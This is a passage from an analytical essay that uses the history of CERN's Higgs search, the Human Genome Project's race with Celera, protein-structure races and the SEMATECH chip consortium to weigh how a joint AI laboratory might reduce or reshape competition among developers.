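| What measures photon energy | Liquid argon | 75,848 lead tungstate crystals |
| Strength of the bump in 2011 data | 2.9 sigma | 3.1 sigma |
| Mass in the July 2012 paper | 126.0 GeV | 125.3 GeV |
| Uncertainty from statistics, then from the equipment and method | ± 0.4, ± 0.4 | ± 0.4, ± 0.5 |
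| Strength of the bump in the July 2012 paper | 5.9 sigma | 5.0 sigma |

Physicists measure the mass of particles in GeV, and a proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV. Sigma measures how unlikely chance alone was to produce the bump. Physicists treat 3 sigma as evidence and 5 sigma as a discovery, as CERN's *ATLAS and CMS submit Higgs-search papers* explains. At 5 sigma, random background would produce a bump that large about once in 3.5 million tries. *Observation of a New Particle in the Search for the Standard Model* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2012) reports 5.9 sigma and gives odds of about one in 590 million.

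Those odds rule out chance, but not a badly calibrated instrument or a mistake in the analysis, which is why the second detector was useful. If the CMS crystals had given wrong energies, the liquid argon in ATLAS would not have repeated the error. The two measured masses differ by 0.7 GeV, less than the combined uncertainty of about 0.85 GeV, so the results are consistent.

The check was not completely independent. *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (CMS Collaboration, 2012) reports that the two teams developed their statistical method together. They also simulated their detectors with the same software. Both had published bumps near 125 GeV in their 2011 data, so each knew where the other would look. The teams fixed their main selection rules before they looked at the new data, so that a physicist who hoped to match the other team's bump could not adjust the rules to produce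 one.

Each team also kept its unpublished results from the other. This was partly rivalry, but it was also scientifically useful, because a team that has seen the other's answer may stop looking for mistakes once it gets the same one. In April 2011, however, someone leaked an internal ATLAS note that reported signs of a Higgs boson at 115 GeV. The collaboration had not approved the note, and later analysis did not confirm the signal.

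CERN had both teams present on the same day, 4 July 2012, so neither could have gained much by skipping a week of checks to announce first. Each reported a signal of about 5 sigma. The teams pooled their measurements only after publishing them separately. Their joint 2015 paper, with more than 5,000 authors, put the Higgs boson's mass at 125.09 GeV, slightly below each team's first estimate.

AI developers could copy this arrangement more easily than they could copy CERN as a whole. They could share an expensive computing cluster while separate teams tested the same model for dangerous behaviour, without seeing each other's results until all had finished. This would keep some rivalry between the teams and use it to find mistakes.

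### Competition inside the experiments

CERN has not always arranged for competing teams to announce a discovery together. In January 1983 the teams on two earlier experiments, UA1 and UA2, reported the W boson, one of the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. UA1 presented its evidence one day before UA2. The following year UA1's leader, Carlo Rubbia, shared the Nobel Prize with Simon van der Meer, whose work on the accelerator had made the discovery possible, but nobody from UA2 received a share. The two teams raced each other even though they used the same machine in the same laboratory and many of the same governments funded them.

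Physicists also compete within each team. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina spent years observing CERN experiments for the book *Epistemic Cultures* (1999). The papers list every member of a collaboration, usually in alphabetical order, so readers can tell very little from the list about what a young physicist did. A physicist's reputation depends much more on what colleagues say and on getting to lead a working group or present a result at a conference. Far more physicists want those opportunities than can have them.

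While ATLAS was being designed, groups from different institutes developed competing technologies for the same part of the detector, and only one could be chosen. The losing groups had spent years on technology that nobody would build, but they usually stayed because leaving would have meant giving up the collider altogether, and because the collaboration needed people to build the other parts.

So the physicists kept competing, but mostly over things a committee could settle. Knorr Cetina observed only a few experiments, before the LHC had produced any data, and there is no comparison group of similar physicists who worked without CERN. Her account is therefore better evidence of how rivalry works inside a collaboration than of how much the collaboration reduces it.

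### The American answer

In 1983 CERN also found the Z boson, a heavier relative of the W. The *New York Times* ran an editorial headlined "Europe 3, U.S. Not Even Z-Zero". That July a panel advising the American government recommended abandoning a half-built collider at Brookhaven, near New York, in favour of a much larger one. This became the Superconducting Super Collider, an 83 km ring in Texas designed for about three times the energy the LHC reaches today.

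Pooling resources had made Europe a stronger competitor, and the United States responded by trying to build a machine that Europe could not match. Armstrong's model shows the same danger when trailing teams merge and close in on the leader. Building a collider faster did not require anyone to cut safety, so the American response was expensive but not deadly.

Congress cancelled the Super Collider in October 1993, after construction had begun. The estimated cost had risen from about $4.4 billion to more than $10 billion. The government had asked other countries, especially Japan, to contribute, but had received little for a machine that Americans had planned as their own.

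The LHC won approval 14 months after the cancellation. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, says it was not a response, because its design was already mature. The LHC also met much of the same resistance. Some members were reluctant to pay for it, and CERN shed about 800 permanent staff during construction to absorb the cost. Canelli, who represents Swiss science on the CERN Council and wants Europe to build the next collider, thinks the difference was the willingness to see the project through. The treaty probably helped, because a CERN member that wanted to withdraw had to give notice and keep paying in the meantime, whereas Congress voted on the Super Collider's money every year.

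The United States then contributed about half a billion dollars to the LHC, without becoming a member of CERN or getting a vote. This collaboration did not end the rivalry, because Congress had cancelled the rival American machine over its cost before the United States joined the European one.

They also kept competing after they joined. Teams at Fermilab, an American laboratory near Chicago, kept searching for the Higgs boson with a smaller collider, the Tevatron, while other Americans worked on ATLAS and CMS. The Fermilab teams presented their evidence on 2 July 2012, two days before CERN's announcement. Symmetry (2012) reported that it was about 3 sigma in the same mass region, which supported the discovery but was not enough to claim it. The Tevatron had closed by then. Its physicists had asked to run it for three more years, but the government had declined to pay.

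Cost therefore explains the end of the rival machines much better than collaboration does. But collaboration may be why the United States did not start another. Once American physicists could work at the LHC, they had less reason to demand a collider at home, and Congress could refuse one without shutting them out of the field. This is plausible but hard to prove, because the Super Collider had also made Congress wary of large physics projects.

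### The next collider

Europe and China have been planning similar particle colliders since 2012. CERN's Future Circular Collider would be a 91 km ring that collides electrons with their antiparticles, positrons, to make large numbers of Higgs bosons. China's Circular Electron Positron Collider would do much the same in a 100 km ring. The Chinese collider would cost 38 billion yuan (roughly $5 billion), according to *CEPC Accelerator EDR Highlights and Collaborations* (Gao, 2026). *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (Physics Today, 2026) gives the European collider's cost as 15.3 billion Swiss francs (about $19 billion).

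In 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences left its proposed collider, the CEPC, out of the national plan for 2026 to 2030. Wang Yifang, who leads the project, told CERN Courier that the team would apply again in 2030 (*CEPC matures, but approval is on hold*, 2025). But if Europe approved its own collider, the FCC, before then, the Chinese physicists would "seek to join FCC, and give up CEPC". Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, called the pause an "opportunity" and described the Chinese project as "in direct competition with CERN" (Taipei Times, 2025). She expected that the Chinese collider would probably have started much sooner than CERN's if it had gone ahead.

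A rival can help a project as well as threaten it. Opponents of the European collider had argued that it was excessive, especially if China was going to do the same research for less money. When China paused its own collider project, a group of local opponents argued instead that China would never have abandoned a collider of real scientific interest.

The CERN Council unanimously adopted a strategy in May 2026 that makes the new collider its preferred successor to the LHC. The Council intends to decide by 2028 whether to build the collider. CERN (2026) says the strategy will "maintain European leadership in high-energy physics while attracting global collaboration". CERN wants the collider to be in Europe, with money and scientists from other countries.

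CERN badly needs money for the planned successor to the LHC. Physics Today reports that many member states are spending more on defence because of the war in Ukraine. It also reports that private donors have pledged $1 billion, the first private gifts to a major CERN project. A cheaper version with two collision points instead of four and no study of the top quark would save only about 15%, because digging accounts for more than a third of the cost. In late October 2026, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) still described difficult funding negotiations ahead.

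The physicists themselves behave more like colleagues than competitors. Daniela Bortoletto of Oxford chaired the committee that reviewed the Chinese detector design, and she also says that Chinese participation could be crucial to the European collider. In CEPC IAC (2025), the Chinese project's advisers urged its detector groups to work more closely with the European ones. In a letter reproduced by Wang's institute in Beijing, IHEP (2026), the team offers to collaborate on magnets and other technology for later machines.

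But the physicists would give up very little by dropping a collider that has no funding, and the offer comes from them rather than from the Chinese government. Wang said in June 2026 that they were still trying to win the government's support for joining. If Europe says no, or has not decided by 2029, they will try again to build their own, and Gao's timeline still has the engineering design going ahead. If Europe approved its collider and China then cancelled a machine it could afford and paid into the European one instead, that would be much better evidence than the Super Collider that a joint project can remove a competing one.

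### Russia

CERN's relations with Moscow are a harder test, because the governments involved were hostile to each other. In 1956 the Soviet Union and its allies set up their own joint laboratory at Dubna, north of Moscow, partly in response to CERN. But a 1967 agreement with the Soviet Union gave CERN's physicists access to a new accelerator at Serpukhov, then the most powerful in the world. Cooperation continued through the rest of the Cold War, and CERN renewed it with Russia in 1993 and 2019 (World Nuclear News, *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, 2024). Workers melted down more than a million brass shell casings from the Soviet navy to make one part of the CMS detector.

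CERN suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In December 2023 the Council decided to let the agreements with Russia and Belarus expire, and relations with Russian institutes ended on 30 November 2024. CERN (2023) stressed that Russian citizens who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay.

Before the war in Ukraine, about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Fewer than 500 remained by the time their access ended, and about 90 others had moved to laboratories in other countries, according to a CERN spokesman quoted in Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. CERN and its partners also had to replace 2.3 million francs a year to run the experiments and, over a longer period, 50 million francs' worth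 of equipment and work.

The Dubna laboratory is an exception. It has its own agreement with CERN because it is formally an international organisation, although nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its employees come from Russia. According to the CERN users' office notice *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, the Council decided not to end that agreement but kept the restrictions it had imposed in March 2022. Dubna's scientists can continue existing work but can't begin new joint projects.

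Physicists disagree about whether the break was right. Hannes Jung, a German member of CMS, wants to keep a channel of communication open. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian member of ATLAS, objects that the Russian institutes supported the war and did military work. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation with Moscow, supports the break and expects relationships to resume when the war ends.

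Nearly sixty years of shared research did not prevent the war. That doesn't prove the research had no effect, as relations might have been worse without it. But it probably could not have restrained the Russian government much. Russia's annual contribution to running the experiments was equal to less than 0.2% of CERN's budget, and losing access to the LHC hurt a few hundred scientists, not the people who decided on the invasion. A joint AI laboratory could restrain governments in a crisis only if leaving it would hurt them much more than this.

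### What made sharing cheap

CERN reduced duplication, though less than its 25 members might suggest. No single European country would have built the LHC, so the duplication CERN could prevent was in the smaller machines that members could afford. Several members built such machines even after joining. Britain ran its own proton accelerator, Nimrod, until 1978, and a large German collider in Hamburg ran until 2007. National programmes shrank over decades as the leading machines outgrew national budgets. CERN let those countries stay in the field when that happened, but it didn't make them stop building their own machines any sooner.

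CERN does not seem to have removed much rivalry among its members. Their governments had little to gain except prestige from finding a new particle first, and the physicists kept competing for jobs and prizes. CERN increased competition with outsiders in 1983 and may have reduced it after 1993, once there was no American machine to match the LHC.

Sharing was easy mainly because the findings were not commercial products. If Germany learns the mass of the Higgs boson, France loses nothing. But an AI developer that publishes how it trained its best model may lose customers within months. Chatham House expects commercial laboratories to keep such details secret even if governments create a CERN for AI.

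It also helped that the valuable part of CERN is the collider, which a departing member cannot copy and take away. When the Council ended cooperation with Russia, it could cut off people's access to the machine. A partner that left a joint AI laboratory could take a copy of the model weights and, in effect, have the whole system the next day. Governments would know this before they joined, so they would probably hold back their best work or insist on security so tight that the laboratory could not publish as CERN does.

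CERN was built to speed up research, whereas some people want a joint AI laboratory to slow AI down. CERN's members set the budget together and share all the results, and this combination produced the most research in the models of competing firms. Faster progress in particle physics poses no obvious danger, so nobody has needed to ask CERN to stop.

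## The Human Genome Project, Celera and competition in biology

The sequence of human DNA has far more commercial value than the mass of the Higgs boson. DNA is a string of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, and sequencing it means reading their order. The human genome is about three billion letters long. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one or more proteins, and a company that finds the gene behind a disease can sell a test for it or look for a drug. Between 1990 and 2003 the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort by laboratories in six countries, sequenced the human genome and gave the results away. In 1998 a private company, Celera, set out to do the same work faster and sell access to the results.

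### Dividing up the genome

The Human Genome Project began in the United States, with a budget of about $200 million a year and a target date of 2005. Laboratories in Britain, Japan, France, Germany and eventually China took part, and 20 centres contributed to the draft sequence. Human DNA comes in separate lengths called chromosomes, and the centres divided the work mostly by chromosome. The Sanger Centre near Cambridge took about a third of the genome. A French centre took chromosome 14, Japanese and German teams took chromosome 21, and Chinese laboratories took part of chromosome 3, about 1% of the genome.

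Centres that shared a chromosome needed to agree on who would sequence which part. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, describe how centres used landmarks that the French laboratory Généthon had identified in the DNA to claim the stretches they planned to sequence. Once one centre had claimed a stretch, the others could work elsewhere without leaving a gap, which reduced duplication. Few centres had to abandon work they had already done, because laboratories had sequenced only about 1% of the genome by early 1996.

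Human geneticists had competed fiercely before this. They raced to be the first to find the gene for a disease such as cystic fibrosis, which could take up to ten years. Teams often worked on overlapping parts of the genome, and the organisers of meetings on single chromosomes worried that participants were sharing less and less. The German geneticist André Rosenthal recalled that people "fought for" research materials.

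Governments competed too. Japan and the United States had quarrelled over trade throughout the 1980s, and their rivalry in genome research was especially intense. Akiyoshi Wada, who led Japan's sequencing work, visited the United States in 1986 to promote an international project and to help pressure the Japanese government for money. As with CERN, governments funded the collaboration partly because they feared falling behind.

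### Release within a day

In February 1996 about 50 people met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome, mainly concerned with coordinating the work, managing competition and preventing duplication. They agreed on the Bermuda Principles, under which centres would post any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters in a public database, preferably within 24 hours, and would not withhold finished sequence. Until then, American policy had given them six months to release their data.

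Cutting the period of privacy from six months to one day removed most of the gain from hoarding data. In six months, a centre that had sequenced a region where doctors suspect a disease gene lies could look for the gene and prepare a patent application before anyone else saw the data. A single day gives it almost no head start in a search that may take years. The centre also has less reason to claim the most promising regions, since everyone will be able to read their sequences.

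Daily release also had a more practical purpose. Maxson Jones and colleagues trace the practice to biologists studying the worm *C. elegans*, who shared unfinished data to coordinate their work and catch mistakes. Two of them, John Sulston in Britain and Robert Waterston in the United States, brought it to the Human Genome Project. When centres post their data every day, a partner can see within weeks that one of them is slow or careless, instead of waiting what may be years for a journal article.

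The members accepted the principles partly out of goodwill and partly because of pressure from funders. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together funded 90% of the human sequencing. To stay in the project, publicly funded researchers in Germany, Japan and France needed exceptions from the data policies they worked under, which conflicted with daily release. As the economist Williams notes in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), American centres that held data back could also expect this to count against them when they next applied for grants. No single funder has that much influence over the leading AI developers.

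### What the members still fought over

Some scientists thought that releasing data so early would spread errors. Others worried that an outsider could download a centre's data, analyse them and publish first. Between 1998 and 2003 the project revised its rules several times to protect centres that planned to publish their own analyses. The members still competed to publish papers, although they no longer competed over who held the data.

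It is also unclear how strictly everyone kept to the rule. Maxson Jones and colleagues call the principles aspirational and flexible in practice, and say only that by 1998 the main funders had "at least ostensibly" allowed their scientists to follow them. Even a delay of several weeks would have left far less time to hoard data than a six-month delay.

The members also disagreed about how many centres the project needed. Many experts thought large-scale sequencing would work better with fewer centres. After Celera entered, four American centres and the Sanger Centre took over most of the work. Competition from Celera therefore made the collaboration more unequal, as smaller partners stayed in the project but had less say over its pace.

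### Celera enters

The public project had faced a private challenge before Celera. In the early 1990s an American entrepreneur, Frederick Bourke, offered to pay Sulston and Waterston to sequence the human genome for a company. The Wellcome Trust had just refused to fund Sulston's work on the worm, because its medical uses were too uncertain. The Trust changed course and helped to fund the new Sanger Centre, largely to keep the human genome out of Bourke's hands. The centre became one of the largest members of the public project.

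In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that Celera would sequence the genome within three years. Venter had founded a non-profit institute in Maryland, where Mark Adams won one of the public project's first sequencing grants in January 1996. Adams then moved to Celera with Venter. The public project could not stop its members from leaving to compete with it.

Celera planned to go faster by skipping the public project's first step, mapping. Sequencing machines could read only several hundred letters of DNA at a time, so both sides broke DNA into random fragments, read them and used a computer to reassemble them by matching the overlaps. The public project first cut the genome into pieces of roughly 150,000 letters and mapped where each belonged, then broke up and reassembled the pieces one at a time. Celera broke up the whole genome at once. This avoided years of mapping but made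 reassembly much harder, because human DNA contains many near-identical repeats and a fragment from one may seem to fit in several places. The approach required fast new machines, which Celera's parent company made and also sold to the public centres.

Celera's main product was early access to the data. According to Williams, drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for it, while universities and other non-profit institutions paid between $7,500 and $15,000 per laboratory. Celera also hoped to profit from gene patents and its own research. After it published its results in 2001, academics could view them free for non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute them, and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Customers paid even though they knew the public project would release everything by 2003. Venter said three drug companies that had signed up "didn't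 want to wait for it."

### The public project speeds up

Within days of Venter's announcement, the Wellcome Trust increased the Sanger Centre's funding so that it could sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. In October 1998 the public project moved its target for a finished sequence from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 the NIH gave about $80 million to three American centres and moved the target for the draft to the spring of 2000.

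The draft changed the project's aim as well as its schedule. The project had been working towards a near-perfect sequence, but the new aim was to put most of the genome in the public domain as soon as possible, even with gaps. This resembles the corner-cutting in models of an AI race, but it was much less dangerous because the centres could and did correct the draft later.

Celera benefited from the public project's openness because it could download new public data each day, while the public centres could not use Celera's data. Celera reported in its 2001 paper that its own fragments covered the genome about five times over, and that it added public data equal to about another three times. Sequencing requires this repetition because a computer uses the overlaps between fragments to put them in order. Waterston, Sulston and Eric Lander, who led one of the American centres, later argued that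 the public data had also given Celera much of the fragments' order, and that Celera therefore had not shown that its method worked alone. Celera's scientists disputed this.

The two sides discussed combining their data, but the talks collapsed in early 2000, largely because Celera wanted exclusive commercial rights to the result for up to five years. American officials then arranged a truce. On 26 June 2000 Venter and Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the public project, joined President Clinton at the White House to announce that both teams had a draft, though neither had finished. The joint announcement meant that neither team could gain by announcing first, as with the Higgs teams at CERN.

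Celera and the public project had also planned to publish together in *Science*. When the journal agreed to let Celera restrict access to its data, the public project's scientists sent their paper to *Nature* instead. The two papers appeared a day apart in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing the human genome, while the public project continued until April 2003.

### Was the second genome a waste?

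Between them, the public project and Celera sequenced nearly all of the genome twice. Celera's direct contribution seems small for that much work. By Williams's count, 1,682 of 27,882 genes, or about 6%, were in Celera's 2001 draft but not yet in the public data, and the public project released all of them within two years. Without Celera, if the public project had kept to the same dates, researchers would have waited a little longer for those genes and lost almost nothing else.

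But the public project might not have kept to the same dates without Celera. George Church of Harvard and several colleagues made one of the first comparisons of the two drafts, and concluded that the rivalry had spurred and improved a public project that might otherwise have been sluggish. In the Harvard Gazette's *In human genome race, competition spurred better science*, Church says that public managers are "highly motivated to undermine the utility and cost-effectiveness of any private resource". If Celera made most of the genome available even a year sooner, that could easily have been worth more than the cost of the duplicated sequencing.

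The changes in funding are good evidence for this, because the Wellcome Trust acted within days and the NIH within a year. It is harder to say how much of the two years the project saved was due to Celera, because the new sequencing machines reached the market at about the same time and the public centres would presumably have bought them anyway. Celera probably deserves credit for the early draft and for some of the faster finish.

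A second sequence could also be used to check the first. Church found the two drafts "surprisingly similar" in the quality of their data and assembly. Their similarity is weaker confirmation than the agreement between the two detectors at CERN, because Celera had used the public data in its own draft, so an error in those data could appear in both. Researchers could still use disagreements between the drafts to identify which parts to examine again.

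### What Celera's restrictions cost

Celera's terms may also have discouraged other scientists from building on its work. Williams tested this by comparing the 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 other genes that entered the public domain in 2001. Celera restricted the use of its genes until the public project sequenced them again in 2002 or 2003. Williams counted what researchers had done with each gene by 2009.

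| By 2009 | Celera genes | Comparison genes |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a disease or other trait | 40% | 56% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

If the Celera genes had matched the comparison genes, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more genes with a test. But the two groups may have differed from the start. Part of the public project had deliberately sequenced medically important genes first, so the genes that Celera sequenced first tended to be ones that interested fewer people. Scientists had already published less about the Celera genes from 1970 to 2000, before most of these genes were sequenced.

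Williams dealt with this in three ways. The simplest was to adjust for the number of earlier papers on each gene and for where the gene lies in the genome. Most of the gaps shrank but none disappeared. Williams summarizes them as a 20 to 30% fall in later research and products. The adjusted estimates range more widely, from about 12% for papers to a little over 20% for diagnostic tests and 35% for tentative links.

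Williams used a panel design, which follows the same genes over time, to avoid comparing Celera genes with different ones. She recorded the research on every gene in each year from 2001 to 2009 and measured how research on a Celera gene changed once the public project had released it, after allowing for changes that affected all genes. A gene that attracts little scientific interest in 2001 usually still attracts little in 2004, so a gene's inherent lack of interest cannot explain why research increases when the restriction ends. While Celera's terms applied, a gene had about 0.11 fewer papers a year, compared with an average of 0.24 for all genes. It was also 8 percentage points less likely to have a tentative link to a trait, compared with an average of 38%.

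The last test uses only Celera genes. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Earlier papers on a gene do not predict which year it was resequenced, so the extra year of restriction was close to randomly assigned. Scientists soon published as many papers each year on the later group as on the earlier one, but less was known about what the later genes do until the data end in 2009. Williams could not rule out that the extra year permanently set research back by a full year. Some of the yearly differences are only weakly significant, but all three methods give results in the same direction.

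These restrictions had an effect even though they were mild and academics could use the data free. One scientist told Williams that it was unclear whether the terms allowed her to share data with her own graduate students. A company that discovered a use for a Celera gene had to reveal its idea in order to negotiate a licence, and Celera, which was developing its own products, might copy it. Companies also seem to have negotiated mostly after they had spent money on the research, when Celera could demand more.

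Some of the missing research may have moved to other genes, in which case science as a whole lost less than 20 to 30 percent. Williams also takes Celera's existence as given. If Celera entered because it hoped to sell data, and its entry sped up the public project, then this comparison leaves out a benefit of the restrictions. A government could have kept that benefit without the restrictions by paying Celera a lump sum to release the genes immediately.

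Gene patents do not seem to have had the same effect. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) linked the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes were already more valuable before they were patented, so simply comparing them with other genes would have been misleading. After accounting for this, they found that gene patents had no important effect on later work, on average.

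The two results are compatible. Scientists can read a public patent application and start work without signing anything, whereas Celera made people accept a contract before they could see its data. The difference in results might have other causes, but it suggests that controlling access to information slows other researchers more than owning rights to it does. If that also holds for AI, a joint laboratory that patented and published its methods might do less harm to outside research than one that kept them secret.

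### Racing for protein structures

The genome race happened only once, but biologists have run thousands of smaller races to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, so economists can compare projects that faced a lot of competition with those that faced little.

Biologists usually find a protein's shape by growing a crystal of it, firing X-rays at the crystal and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. They then deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used 20,434 of these models, each the first of its kind. The archive is unusually good for studying haste because it records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the model. It also calculates standard measures of quality, including how much detail the X-ray data contain and how well the model fits them, so a team cannot exaggerate how careful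 it was.

Hill and Stein counted two teams as racing if they had worked on the same or a very similar protein and the loser had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public. This count misses teams that gave up earlier, and it doesn't measure how much competition a team expected, which is what would make it hurry. So they also estimated how attractive each protein had looked in advance. They used features such as the species it came from and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often other scientists would cite it.

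Proteins at the 10th percentile of this measure had about a 6% chance of being in a race, and the chance was about 4 percentage points higher for high-potential proteins, those at the 90th percentile. Teams finished high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of their work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The same head scientist also did worse work on high-potential proteins than on others, so careless people choosing exciting projects does not fully explain the lower quality.

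Exciting proteins might simply be harder to work out. Adjusting for the size of the protein reduced the estimated fall in quality by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also made a more informative comparison, with structural genomics consortia. These are publicly funded groups, partly inspired by the Human Genome Project, whose goal is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish journal articles on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less to gain from being first. Hill and Stein's estimates imply these changes as a protein goes from low to high potential:

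| | Ordinary laboratories | Consortia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

Ordinary laboratories hurried when a protein was important, whereas the consortia took longer. Both groups did lower-quality work on important proteins, either because these proteins are somewhat harder or because consortium scientists also care a little about being first. Hill and Stein attribute only the difference between the groups, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. The two groups produced work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, which makes it less likely that the consortia just had better scientists or equipment.

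On average, the consortia deposited a structure 0.6 years after collecting the data, compared with 1.7 years for ordinary laboratories, mainly because they often skipped writing an article. Less competition therefore went with more care on the important proteins and faster release overall. Collaboration may not slow AI down, as some people hope it will, because researchers who no longer compete for credit also have less reason to hold results back.

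Racing also led to duplicated work. If a rushed structure is too poor to use in designing a drug, another team usually has to start again with a new crystal. About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures lacked the detail that drug designers are said to need. Later teams made up about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. The higher figure counts every repeated structure, including those that were no better than the original, so the true cost is probably closer to the lower figure. Reducing rivalry can therefore prevent repeated work even if the rivals never divide up the research.

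Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which scientists imagined a project with more or less competition. Structural biologists who imagined more competition said they would work faster and do slightly fewer checks, and their quality score was about 3% lower. Answers from most other fields surveyed, from ecology to optics, went in the same direction. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than the archive data, but they make it less likely that the finding is limited to proteins.

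The scientists were racing for fairly modest rewards. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal, but could still get most of the credit. An AI developer that expects the winner to take most of a very large market has a stronger reason to hurry, although its customers will notice if the product is bad.

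These races belong to a period that has partly ended. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). A biologist who can look up a good prediction has less to gain from being first to do the experiment.

### What openness did for the outsider

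The public genome project is a better example than CERN of collaboration reducing competition among its members. Researchers who had fought over materials divided up the genome and released their data almost immediately. Each gave up a real commercial or scientific advantage by doing so. They accepted this because the funders insisted and every other centre had to do the same.

Openness did not keep Celera out, and it narrowed the leader's lead, as in the models of racing. Celera took nine months to produce fragments covering the genome five times over. At that pace, using the public data saved it about five months of work, which was a lot in a race that lasted less than three years. Celera could also see how far the public project had got without revealing its own progress.

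The Bermuda Principles bound only those who took money from the project's funders. To keep their data from Celera, the public centres would have had to withhold them from everyone or impose a licence like Celera's. Either would have delayed the research the project was meant to support. A joint AI project that published its methods daily would face the same choice, and its competitors would probably include companies with much more money than Celera had.

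Openness did limit how much Celera could earn. Because the public project was going to release everything by 2003, Celera could sell little more than a head start of a year or two. It later turned to medical products, and in 2005 it put its human sequence in the public databases. The free public substitute had removed most of the reason to compete, but only after both sides had paid to sequence the genome. Companies that give away AI model weights put similar pressure on those that sell access to their models.

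That pressure may not last as long in AI. The human genome only had to be sequenced well once, so nobody had much reason to race for it after 2003. AI developers replace their models every few months, and customers may still pay for this year's model even if last year's is free.

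## SEMATECH and other consortia of competing firms

SEMATECH was a research consortium set up in 1987 by American chip makers. Its members sold competing products, as the leading AI developers do, so unlike the public genome centres they had customers to lose. Several members also published financial accounts, which economists could use to check whether they spent less on research after joining.

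### Fourteen companies and a common rival

The United States lost its lead in world chip sales to Japan in 1986, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH semiconductor manufacturing equipment development*. The next year a Pentagon advisory board warned that the decline of American chip makers might threaten national security. The Defense Department agreed to pay half of SEMATECH's research budget of about $200 million a year, and 14 companies joined, including Intel, AMD, IBM, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Micron. SEMATECH was partly a copy of the joint research projects that Japanese chip companies had run in the late 1970s, which many Americans thought had helped Japan catch up.

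*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each SEMATECH member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These limits favoured large companies, since one with $5 billion of chip sales paid 0.3% and one with $50 million paid 2%. Executives of smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues, or could not spare their best engineers for a year or more. More than half of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were on loan from members. They worked at its site in Austin, Texas, for six to 30 months, then took what they had learned back to their employers.

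The members pooled research on how to make chips and kept their chip designs to themselves. SEMATECH bought and tested manufacturing equipment and passed on the results. One of its first goals was to shrink the lines etched on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), so that more circuits would fit on each chip. Its by-laws barred it from selling chips, and members could spend as much as they liked on their own research.

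Only American-owned companies could join. In 1988 SEMATECH turned down Hitachi's American subsidiary and, according to Flamm and Wang, also NEC, which had a factory in the United States. At first, equipment makers that developed a product with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and only members could license SEMATECH's findings for the first two years. These rules discouraged free riding by making non-members wait. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the ban on equipment sales in late 1991. But members kept the right to buy the new equipment first, which could put them six to nine months ahead of non-members.

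### Why three members left

SEMATECH originally aimed to develop the manufacturing technology for the next generation of chips. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, found that this was hard to do and that SEMATECH turned to more general technology and to the companies that supply chip makers with equipment. Its spending on projects with these companies rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991.

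Equipment was probably also easier for competitors to agree on, because a more reliable etching machine helps every member and none has to show the others how it runs its factory. But some members had joined for the factory research. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had stopped developing processes for advanced chips and was giving money to equipment companies instead.

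So the collaboration moved away from what the members competed on. A consortium of AI companies might do the same, planning at first to share training methods but ending up developing better cooling systems for data centres. That would save money, but the companies would still have almost as much to compete over.

### How much research the dues replaced

Irwin and Klenow wanted to know why firms had joined SEMATECH. If the members had joined to commit each other to research that none would do alone because too much of the benefit would go to competitors, their total research spending should have risen by up to the 1% of sales that they paid in dues. If they had joined to share research that each would otherwise have paid for separately, their total spending should have fallen, because the joint work replaced several copies of the same project.

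The study used the accounts of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, which gave 689 yearly observations. Only six of SEMATECH's 14 members were in this sample, because it covered companies whose main business was chips, and members such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard mostly sold other things.

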